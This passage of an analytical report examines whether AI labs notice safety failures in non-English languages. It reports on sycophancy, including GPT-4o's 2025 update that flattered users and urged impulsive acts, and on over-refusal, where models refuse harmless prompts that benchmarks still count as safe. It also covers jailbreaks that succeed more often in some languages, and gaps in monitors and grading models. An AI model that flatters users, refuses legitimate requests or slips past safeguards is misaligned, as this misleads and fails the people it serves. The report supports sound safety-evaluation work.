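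To test long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. Automated attacks can run on an even larger scale. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Software like this could in principle try hundreds of languages, but the lab must first define what counts as a successful attack, and a lab that had never thought about syrup strengths wouldn't include them in its definition.

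Anthropic's results on suicide and self-harm also suggest that a fix may not reach everyone who uses a model. On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 94% of the long test conversations. Through the API, which other companies use to build apps, the figure was 60% when the model had no system prompt (a set of standing instructions). Claude.ai's system prompt contains safety advice, but a company in Lagos that builds a counselling app on Claude has to write its own. The real gap is probably smaller, since most apps have some instructions and Anthropic switched off its other safeguards for the test. The margins of error are also wide (7 and 14 percentage points). Still, users of local apps depend on developers who may know much less about suicide than Anthropic does.

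### Singapore's exercises and the international test

Some governments have organised testing in languages that labs neglect. In November 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the experts tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama, for biased stereotypes, once in English and once in a language of their own country: Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Thai or Vietnamese. Another 308 people took part online in December, some of them in Tamil.

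The experts from each country first chose the biases that mattered most there. India's group added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance, neither of which was among IMDA's common categories. The experts then wrote to the models as ordinary users would, without trying to trick them. They flagged 2,209 answers, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. Of those, 86% took only one prompt each. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were particularly effective at producing biased answers.

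Regional languages produced 69.4% of the accepted cases and English only 30.6%. It would be easy to conclude that the models were more than twice as likely to fail in regional languages, but these are shares of the successful attempts. A failure rate would need the number of all attempts:

failure rate = biased answers ÷ prompts tried

A Thai sociologist can probably write more and better prompts in Thai than in English. IMDA accepts that the testers' language skills influenced the result and treats the result as indicative.

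The scoring rewarded testers for getting a biased answer with a single prompt, partly because such prompts are easy to turn into automated tests. A lab can keep running those tests on every new model after the exercise ends, so they are probably the most lasting way for an exercise like this to produce fixes. Humane Intelligence had also run a test open to all residents of a country, which *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reviews alongside Singapore's. In both cases the organisers chose the subject. When Singapore repeated its challenge with more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries, they tested whether AI apps leak data (IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026)). Neither Singapore challenge covered wrong medical advice. The officials know how much is left to test. One of them, Ramiah, told GovInsider in *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that guardrails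 which seem robust in English "can quietly fail when users switch languages".

A larger exercise involved government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report translating 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though they translated only part of the set into some of these languages. The prompts covered jailbreaks, privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. The institutes gave the prompts to two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and people who knew each language checked the answers.

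Safeguards were slightly weaker overall in languages other than English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The biggest weakness was jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. Privacy results were worse in English than in the other languages.

A third language model also graded the answers, and its mistakes matter because automated monitoring relies on similar software. Human checkers disagreed with its grades on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the grading model had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. In one case, someone asked about DNA-testing a lock of hair from a named man. The answer suggested getting legal advice but explained that the test needed hair with the root attached.

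A lab can't assume that automated grading works well in every major language, even one with as much digital text as Japanese. It doesn't necessarily fail in minor languages either, since people disagreed with the grading model on at most 5% of answers in Kiswahili.

The Canadian team that handled Cantonese found that machine translation kept producing Mandarin and needed heavy correction. The team judged the answers from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts about malicious uses were no longer valid tests there, because what counts as harmful had changed with the country, even though the language was the same.

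Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) drew a related distinction in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. Paid speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino, wrote prompts likely to draw out harmful answers and labelled each harm as global or local. People almost anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as instructions for making a bomb. Recognising a local harm takes knowledge of a particular culture or history. For example, an insult to an ethnic group might depend on a nickname that outsiders would read as an ordinary word.

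The distinction helps predict when people benefit from testing done elsewhere. If a tester in Ohio finds a global harm, users in Manila benefit too, as long as the fix also works in Filipino. But that tester probably wouldn't think to look for a harm local to Manila. The wrong dose is partly global and partly local. Everyone agrees that poisoning a child is harmful, but a tester needs some local knowledge to know which syrups the pharmacies in Kano sell.

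### What ratings reward

Labs mostly ask paid raters to compare answers. The rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, the lab trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts what raters will prefer:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is two points higher, the probability is about 88%. The lab then trains the chatbot to give answers with high scores. The lab can similarly use ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, by predicting which answers users will like and adding that prediction to the score.

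OpenAI discovered the danger of training on user ratings in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Combined with other changes, this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

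A small example with made-up scores illustrates how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0.2 from the prediction of users' clicks, while a flattering answer gets 0.8 and 0.6. The total is:

total reward = main reward + weight × click reward

With a weight of 0.25, the candid answer wins by 1.05 to 0.95, but with a weight of 1, the flattering answer wins by 1.4 to 1.2. Raising the weight therefore makes training push the model towards flattery, even though the answers and the raters' opinions of them are the same.

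OpenAI's usual pre-release tests showed good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it released the version. Users soon posted absurd examples on social media, and on 28 April, three days after the release, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. When it launched GPT-5 that August, OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances.

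So the ratings failed to reveal the harm, and people were giving good ratings because of it. The mother in Kano might likewise have clicked the thumbs-up under a clear and confident answer. If a lab trained on her click, it would teach the model to give more answers like that one, which is worse than getting no feedback from her.

OpenAI restored the old model for everyone, so people who never complained also got the fix. This is good evidence that complaints in one place can protect users in another. But the flattery was easy to spot and appeared in conversations worldwide. If the model had flattered only people who wrote in Hausa, the ratings would have looked just as good, and OpenAI staff would have seen far fewer posts about it.

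Ratings also supply material for tests. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error, removes identifying details, and checks whether each new model makes the same mistake. Astra repeated these errors significantly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This method is sensible because one person's complaint can stay useful for years, but it covers only errors that someone recognised. OpenAI's main safety benchmarks have a similar limit. The company builds them around real conversations that its existing models handled poorly, so its staff or software had to notice the problem first.

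### Where the raters live

OpenAI didn't say which countries or languages the ratings came from when it explained the GPT-4o episode. Labs used to publish more about their paid raters. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which described a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and surveyed them, and 19 replied. Roughly a fifth of those identified as Filipino, another fifth as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. But more than 96% of the training data was in English, so the raters were much more international than the conversations they rated.

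According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, the company finds workers through data platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and attack its models. The passage describes pay and working conditions but names no countries or languages. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in that part of the new card.

A list of countries would be less informative than it sounds. *TIME* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya to label descriptions of violence and abuse so that it could build a filter. They worked for Sama, the contractor whose moderators in Nairobi handled Facebook posts from Ethiopia. Their job was to judge the text that OpenAI sent them. It didn't include reporting how Kenyans use chatbots and what goes wrong, although they could have told the company a good deal about both.

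### Grouping conversations with Clio

Automated monitoring is the strongest reason to think that labs can notice harm without reports. Labs often use classifiers to look for a set list of harms. Anthropic also has a tool, Clio, that doesn't need such a list (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

A Claude model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and records features such as the language. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, giving similar summaries similar numbers, and groups the summaries whose numbers are close. Claude then writes a title and description for each group and sorts the groups into broader topics. Clio drops any group with too few users or conversations, and a further check removes descriptions that might identify someone. Anthropic's staff can browse the remaining groups without reading the conversations.

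Nobody has to choose the topics beforehand, so Clio can find topics its makers didn't expect. Japanese conversations, for instance, dealt with elder care and ageing unusually often. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, in various languages, and it identified the right topic about 94% of the time. Claude wrote those conversations, though, and real ones contain more slang, misspellings and switching between languages.

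Anthropic's classifiers sometimes missed harmful material when a user asked Claude to translate it. Clio picked up these conversations, so Anthropic could see the weakness without waiting for a complaint or a news story.

The rule that removes small groups protects people's privacy, but it can hide problems in languages that appear in few conversations. Suppose a sample of a million conversations includes 300 in Hausa, of which six are about children's medicines. Six would be too few to form their own group, so Clio would either drop them or combine them with thousands of similar conversations in English and Hindi. A problem specific to Hausa would not appear in the description of that larger group. Anthropic could avoid this by running Clio on a sample of only Hausa conversations, which would be fairly cheap, but someone would have to think of doing it.

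Even then, Clio would probably describe the mother's conversation as something like "advice on medicine for young children", which is accurate but wouldn't make anyone suspect the dose was wrong.

### Counting users in distress

OpenAI has used monitoring to estimate how many people talk to ChatGPT in a crisis. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users then, so these percentages amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI could not have made these estimates from complaints, because people who are suicidal or psychotic seldom report it to a company.

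To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad responses, and asked mental health experts to review them. It then measured how often the signs appeared and trained the model to respond better. In tests of the new model, unsatisfactory responses fell by 65 to 80%. The experts came from a network of nearly 300 doctors and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries, which should have helped OpenAI to recognise distress outside America. However, two experts judging the same response agreed only 71 to 77% of the time.

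OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events can make a big difference to the estimates. Differences between languages could have the same effect, because the share of users that a classifier flags depends on how well it works:

share flagged = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

In a hypothetical example, two languages each have a million users, 1,500 of whom are suicidal. A classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of the other users in each language, or about 500 people. If it detects 90% of the real cases in the first language, it will flag about 1,850 people in total. If it detects only 45% in the second, perhaps because people there describe despair as tiredness or a pain in the chest, it will flag about 1,175. Distress would seem about a third less common among users of the second language, and a lab might reasonably decide that it was less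 urgent to address there.

The lab could correct for this if it knew the detection rate in each language. To measure that rate, speakers of the language would have to find cases without the classifier. At a prevalence of 0.15%, they would need to read the conversations of about 67,000 randomly chosen users to find 100 cases, which would intrude on many people who weren't in distress. A broader classifier that picks out anything remotely sad would save them most of this reading, but it might miss the same unfamiliar expressions.

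OpenAI's published estimates of how many people tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts are for the whole world, so Nigeria's health ministry couldn't use them to find out how many Nigerians do.

### Misuse in countries that rarely complain

AI companies also publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models, and many of the cases come from places that hardly appear in other records. In February 2025 OpenAI described a covert campaign around Ghana's presidential election. That October it reported on scammers who seemed to be working from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Chinese hacker had spent nine months using Claude in attacks on Vietnamese telecoms companies and government databases.

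The labs noticed these cases even though users would rarely have reported them. The offenders wouldn't have reported themselves, and someone who loses money to a scammer in Myanmar usually can't tell that a chatbot wrote the messages.

It's harder to say how often AI companies notice misuse, because they choose which cases to publish. They also share leads with other technology companies, so not every case began with their own monitoring. They usually respond to misuse by banning the accounts, which stops the people involved for a while but doesn't fix the safety problem unless the company also changes a filter or the model.

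Scammers are easier to find than most harmed users because they often explain what they want in the chat, repeat it day after day, and use methods that investigators have seen before. The mother in Kano asked one question and broke no rules, so a system designed to find users who do harm would probably not flag her.

### What a monitor has to know

A classifier needs a definition of the harm and enough examples to recognise it. OpenAI could count suicidal users because psychiatrists have spent decades describing the signs, and those signs appear in what people write. GPT-4o's flattery was also in the text, but OpenAI had no measure of it until users complained. Clio groups conversations without needing a definition of the harm, but someone still has to look at a group and realise that something is wrong with it.

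A wrong dose is harder to catch. A lab could have a stronger model recheck medical answers against a reference book, in Hausa as well as in English. This would catch some errors, such as a dose that is too large for any two-year-old. But it would miss the error in the mother's case, because the strength of her syrup wasn't in the conversation. At most, a reviewer could notice that the model should have asked for it. Someone has to know that parents mix up the strengths to add that to the list of checks, and any pharmacist in Kano could have told the lab that they do.

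Labs could also look for faults they haven't thought of by having local experts read a random sample of conversations, with the users' permission. The samples wouldn't have to be very large. For a fault that doesn't show up once in n randomly chosen conversations, a common rule of thumb gives:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence

If a Hausa-speaking doctor read 300 conversations about children's medicines and found no dangerous advice, the true rate would probably be below 1%. The reading might take a week or two. It would miss rarer faults and those that don't show in the text, like the one in the mother's case. An error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 pieces of dangerous advice in a million conversations.

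## Experiments on safety in different languages

A lab that gets no reports from Hausa speakers can still protect them if its models are as safe in Hausa as in English and its classifiers recognise harm equally well in both. Researchers can test this without waiting for complaints by giving a system equivalent material in several languages and comparing the results.

### The gap in early models

The first tests found a large gap in safety between low-resource and high-resource languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that harmful requests in low-resource languages got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% in high-resource languages. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages, even for users who weren't trying to get it. *LLM Safety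 Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies that covers both results, attributes the gap mainly to training, since models had seen little text in these languages and labs had designed most safety methods for English.

People still quote these figures, but labs have replaced the models several times since. Newer tests give a more mixed picture.

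### Sixty-one configurations in ten languages

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. They ran most of the models at four settings, which differ mainly in how much randomness goes into an answer, making 61 configurations in total. The prompts were MultiJail's 315 supposedly harmful requests, in English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, giving about 1.9 million answers.

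GPT-5.2 graded the answers. Refusals counted as safe, as did answers that gave only general information of no practical use. Two of the researchers graded 300 answers themselves and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of them.

A raw failure rate mixes several causes. If a model gives more unsafe answers in Swahili than in English, it may be unusually weak in Swahili, Swahili may be hard for every model, or a handful of prompts may be causing the trouble. To separate these, the researchers borrowed a method from exam design, where it distinguishes a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

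probability of a safe answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]))

- θ is the model's general safety
- δ is how much safer the model is in this language than its general safety would suggest (negative if it is less safe)
- β is the prompt's difficulty in English
- γ is the language's difficulty for all models
- τ is any extra difficulty that this prompt has in this language
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

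In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. In an invented example where α and θ are 1 and β is −1, the bracket equals 2, so the model answers safely in English about 88% of the time. If, in Swahili, γ is 0.3, the prompt's τ is 0.7 and δ is zero, the bracket falls to 1 and the share of safe answers falls to 73%. Most of that drop is specific to this prompt, so a lab that retrained the model on Swahili in general might miss the fault.

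The formula alone doesn't determine γ and τ, because adding an amount to γ and subtracting it from every τ leaves all the predictions unchanged. To settle on values, the researchers chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for those prompts.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, although the early studies gave reason to expect it to be the safest or close to it.

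| Model family | Configurations | Least safe in English | Unsafe answers, all languages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | 16 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 5 | 2 | 2.3–4.4% |
| Gemini (Google) | 24 | 0 | 3.5–11.8% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 12 | 0 | 4.2–6.6% |

OpenAI's models still followed the earlier pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Grok showed the opposite pattern, giving unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Most of that difference came from versions of Grok that answer without reasoning first.

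The figure of 22 makes the reversal look more widespread than it is, because four settings of one model behave similarly. When the researchers counted each model once, 6 of the 16 were least safe in English. DeepSeek also gave unsafe answers so rarely that its ranking probably depends on small differences.

On a second set of prompts, English was again the worst language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but the group had gained eight GPT configurations and lost eight Grok ones. It therefore seems fairly clear that English can be a model's weakest language, but less clear which models this applies to.

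Most of the 16 models were small and fast, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the labs' best models are now much more capable. Vij and colleagues, whose results slightly favoured English, also tested older models.

### Refusing without understanding

Grok's better results in Bengali might only reflect a failure to understand the prompts, since a model can't give harmful help with a request it can't read. To check this, the Stanford researchers had another model identify answers in which Grok had failed to understand the language, for example by asking for a translation or replying about something unrelated. These made up about 2% of its answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Without them, 22.3% of Grok's answers in English were still unsafe, compared with 16.1% in Javanese and 12.5% in Bengali.

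The check would not catch a model that refused because of one alarming word without understanding the rest of the sentence, which does seem to happen. In *TukaBench* (2026), a set of tests in English and African languages, models often refused about half of the harmless prompts, apparently because some of the words looked dangerous. They refused about as often in English as in the African languages, but gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers in the African languages.

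MultiJail also counts unnecessary refusals as safe. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 recheck the benchmark's 315 English prompts, and it rated 45 as mostly or entirely harmless. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the asker's credit card. A model that refuses to answer it is scored as safe, even though it has failed to help someone who may be about to lose money. If Grok refuses such questions more often in Bengali, part of its apparent safety in that language is unhelpfulness.

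*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) avoided this problem by pairing harmful requests with similar harmless ones, in up to 60 languages. Some of the open models that were hardest to misuse also refused many harmless requests. Whether a model did worse in English or in other languages again depended on the model. A Llama model from Meta was weakest in English, while an open model called Olmo was much weaker in other languages.

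Neuwinger and colleagues then gave several models extra safety training in many languages, which narrowed the gap. The training helped nearly as much in languages it did not include. This is some of the best evidence that a fix made for one group of users can help others who never complained. However, some of the models refused more harmless requests afterwards.

The mother in Kano would almost certainly get an answer, so the main danger to her child is probably that the answer is wrong. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages and found that outright refusals were rare. The highest refusal rate was 2%, for the older GPT-4o in Zulu, and Gemini 3 Flash never refused.

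### What translated prompts miss

MultiJail consists of English prompts and their translations into the other nine languages. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali check 945 of the translations, and the speakers found noticeable faults in 11%. One translation turned a question about selling drugs to children into one about selling them medicine. The models answered the mistranslated question more readily, and the grading probably treated some reasonable answers as failures. Errors like this make models look less safe in a language than they are.

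Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, though, so bad translations mostly produced a few extreme cases and don't explain much of the overall pattern. Some perfectly translated prompts also had a high τ. Native speakers reviewed 30 of these and thought 12 involved a cultural mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI that means less in Bengali.

A larger problem is that someone had to think of each harm in MultiJail in English first, so no translation of it will contain a question about the syrups on sale in Kano. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) instead contains 2,951 short prompts originally written in Albanian, including 354 on health topics such as dangerous self-medication. But these are all in standard Albanian, so they leave out the dialect and slang in which people often say the most harmful things.

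When Neuwinger and colleagues adapted prompts to a culture by swapping in local groups, institutions and events, most models gave fewer harmful answers. But the models failed on different requests than they did with translated prompts, so a lab that tested only translations would have missed some of the failures.

Zhang and colleagues examined whether a lab could estimate how safe its model is in a language it hasn't tested. They hid all the results for one language and predicted them from the other nine. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, their formula ranked the safe one higher 87.5% of the time. Removing τ didn't change this result, because nobody can know τ for a language without test results. A lab could use this method to roughly estimate its model's safety in Hausa, but the estimate would miss any faults specific to Hausa.

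Such faults seem most common in the languages with the least data. In Javanese, 44% of prompts were noticeably harder than the language's general difficulty would suggest. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more from one attempt to the next, which would make a user's complaint harder for an engineer to reproduce.

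### Agreeing with the user

A chatbot can also do harm by telling people what they want to hear, as GPT-4o did in 2025. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, looked for this habit in six open models and 38 languages. They gave the models prompts on 33 topics, each with two ready-made replies, one agreeing with the user and the other disagreeing or refusing. The models didn't write anything. For each reply, the researchers calculated how natural the model found it:

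score = average of log(probability of each token)

A token is a word or part of a word. The model counted as sycophantic for a prompt if the agreeing reply had the higher score. The study included about 1.1 million of these comparisons.

| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Languages almost absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
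| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models were most sycophantic in the last group of languages, which includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The gap between groups was about as wide for illegal activities and drug use as for technology and entertainment. On the dangerous subjects, several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

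Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M are exceptions. Their developers had put particular work into languages such as those of India, and the gap disappeared in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. A lab can apparently serve a language well if it decides to. But Sarvam-M's rate nearly tripled in the languages outside its scope, so the benefit depended on which languages its developers had chosen.

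Shah and colleagues don't address one weakness in their method. They avoided written answers so that a model's poor grammar wouldn't confuse the results, but a model that couldn't read either reply would choose more or less at random and might well end up near 50%. Some of the rates between 45% and 57% could therefore reflect incomprehension more than flattery. Rates above 70% on dangerous subjects are harder to explain this way. All the models were also fairly small, a choice the researchers defend partly by arguing that people with poor internet connections are more likely to use models that can run on their own devices.

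If chatbots do flatter people more in Burmese, their users' ratings are no more likely to reveal it than GPT-4o's were.

### Hausa and the evidence on African languages

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude from the 50 studies they reviewed that protection remains substantially weaker in low-resource languages. Grok's results seem to conflict with this conclusion, but the conflict can be partly explained. Several of the studies tested older models or small open ones. The review also covers only papers in English, and researchers who find a dramatic gap may be more likely to publish it than those who find none. Low-resource languages are probably still at greater risk on average, with large exceptions among the models that people actually use.

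The review found few safety tests for African languages, one of which covers Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Igala. The review also cites a case similar to the mother's, in which Inuwa-Dutse showed in 2025 that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had told people in Hausa that toxic local products were safe for humans. A test translated from English probably wouldn't include those products.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside small open models for a possible cause. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read harmful and harmless English prompts, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Earlier research had linked the resulting pattern to refusal. They then did the same in Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English pattern reappeared:

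share retained = (English pattern · Hausa pattern) ÷ (English pattern · English pattern)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding the results. A share of 100% would mean that the Hausa pattern contained the whole English one. The share was below 10% in almost every case, and between about −4% and 1% for Hausa. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%.

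This suggests that the training that teaches these models to refuse in English barely changes how they process Hausa. It doesn't prove that they answer harmful requests in Hausa, because the researchers didn't examine the answers and a model might refuse through another internal mechanism.

A lab can also damage a model in one language without noticing. *HerHealthEval* (2026) tested a model before and after extra training on questions about women's health in English, French and Arabic, measuring how often it wrongly treated a case that needed a doctor as routine. The rate barely changed in English, from 72% to 71%, but rose from about 64% to 99% in French and Arabic, meaning the model missed 173 of 174 such cases. A lab that checked only English would have concluded that the training had done no harm. French is a high-resource language, so plenty of training text doesn't guarantee protection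 from this kind of damage. A further round of training brought the rate below 60% in all three languages.

### Five classifiers against native speakers

Labs rely on classifiers to find harms that nobody reports. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, a small and a larger version of the guard model Qwen3Guard, and the guard model PolyGuard.

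The experiment used two difficult kinds of sentence from hate-speech tests that native speakers had written or checked. Some were hateful but contained no slurs or swearing. Others were harmless but resembled hate, for example because they quoted a hateful remark to condemn it. A system that reacts mainly to individual words will tend to get both kinds wrong.

For each system and language, the researchers calculated how often the system would rank a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. They compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same sentences, which ranged from 70% in French to 99% in English. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers.

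Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French. These results are weak evidence of the systems' quality, because the native speakers set a low standard by labelling more than half of the harmless French sentences as hateful. The fourth exception was PolyGuard in Dutch, by a narrow margin.

The more capable systems scored higher on average, but their scores varied more between languages. In nine of the languages, the ranking score rose from an average of 65% for the small Qwen3Guard to 81% for both the larger version and PolyGuard. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages grew from 20 percentage points to 29 for the larger Qwen3Guard and 33 for PolyGuard. PolyGuard's developers had trained it on both Arabic and Hindi, so listing a language as supported doesn't guarantee that a system works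 well in it.

Gaps like these can be partly due to chance, because the best and worst of many noisy results will usually differ even when the true rates are the same. If a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and was tested on 100 sentences in each, the expected gap from luck alone would be about nine points. Sabadin and colleagues therefore shuffled their data to see how large a gap chance would produce. For the share of hate that the larger Qwen3Guard missed, chance would produce a gap of about 24 points, and the actual gap was 69.

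### When both errors fall on one language

A lab usually sets a threshold above which its classifier flags a message. If it lowers the threshold, the classifier catches more harm and also flags more harmless speech. It is natural to conclude that a language will suffer from either over-flagging or under-protection, depending on the setting. But that holds only if the classifier can tell the two kinds of message apart. A classifier that can't do so flags the same share of both, which means that:

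share of harmless messages flagged + share of harmful messages missed = 100%

If a classifier can't tell harmful messages from harmless ones in a language, and it flags 60% of the harmless messages, it will miss 40% of the harmful ones. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. In a language that it reads well, the same classifier might flag 20% of the harmless messages and miss 10% of the harmful ones, so speakers of the first language get more of both errors. The word list did worse than chance in English, where it flagged 53% of the harmless sentences and only 39% of the hateful ones.

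The table gives both error rates for the two larger guard models in four of the languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

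PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues present Arabic as a case of both failures in one language. Their claim about missed hate is well supported. Their claim about harmless sentences is weaker, because PolyGuard flagged many of them in every language and the differences between languages were no larger than chance would produce. Facebook's moderation also made both kinds of mistake in Arabic.

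Counting only false positives could mislead a lab about how well its filters work in Hindi. By that measure, all three guard models worked best for Hindi speakers, because they flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language. But they also missed the most hate in Hindi. The word list flagged nothing in Hindi, so it had no false positives but missed all the hate. Its Hindi entries were in the Devanagari script, while the test sentences were in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi is online. The toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the hate in the same sentences, so the script itself doesn't prevent detection.

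Other guard models make the opposite mistake and flag too many safe prompts. According to its developers, the smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) missed less harm in every other group of languages than in English, but it flagged 69% of safe prompts in Indian languages and 63% in Southeast Asian ones. A lab that used it to look for harm in Hindi would miss very few harmful messages but would have to search through many false alarms. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful and the model caught all of them, more than 98% of its flags would be wrong.

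The test by Sabadin and colleagues has several limits. The sentences are artificial and deliberately hard, so error rates in ordinary conversation should be lower. The guard models were built to judge requests to chatbots, which is a different task from finding hate speech. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the gaps for Hausa or Amharic may well be wider. The three researchers also work for or advise Tuteliq, which sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and the paper argues for the kind of approach Tuteliq takes. They didn't test its products, and they published the tested systems' output on every sentence so that others can check the results.

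### From exposure to notice

These experiments are good evidence of how a system responds to risky messages, but the number of people harmed also depends on how often people send them. Suppose a model fails on 20% of risky questions in English and 10% in Hausa. If Hausa speakers ask three times as many risky questions per person, perhaps because fewer of them can see a doctor, they will still get 1.5 times as many harmful answers on average as English speakers.

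Most of the experiments, like the labs' own safety tests, also use requests for something harmful, so they are a poor guide to how models answer innocent questions such as the mother's.

It is even harder to infer what a lab notices, because every experiment of this kind relies on knowing the correct answers in advance. Sabadin and colleagues know that the larger Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the Hindi hate because native speakers had labelled the sentences beforehand. A lab that runs a classifier on real conversations has no such labels, so it sees only the messages that the classifier flags. If the classifier missed 77% of the hate in those conversations, hate in Hindi would seem rarer to the lab than it is. The open systems in the test may also differ a good deal from the ones that labs run privately.

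Labs can also learn about faults from published tests, but those tests have gaps too. MultiJail includes Bengali and Swahili, so a lab can read about its model's failures in those languages without hearing from any users, but the test doesn't include Hausa.

Researchers could test more directly whether the language of a report affects how labs respond. They could find a fault that occurs in both English and Hausa, report it in each language through the same form, and record how long the lab takes to reply and to fix it. Human Rights Myanmar did something similar with Facebook, but in only one country, so it had nothing to compare the results with.

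## Three cases of AI harm traced from notice to fix

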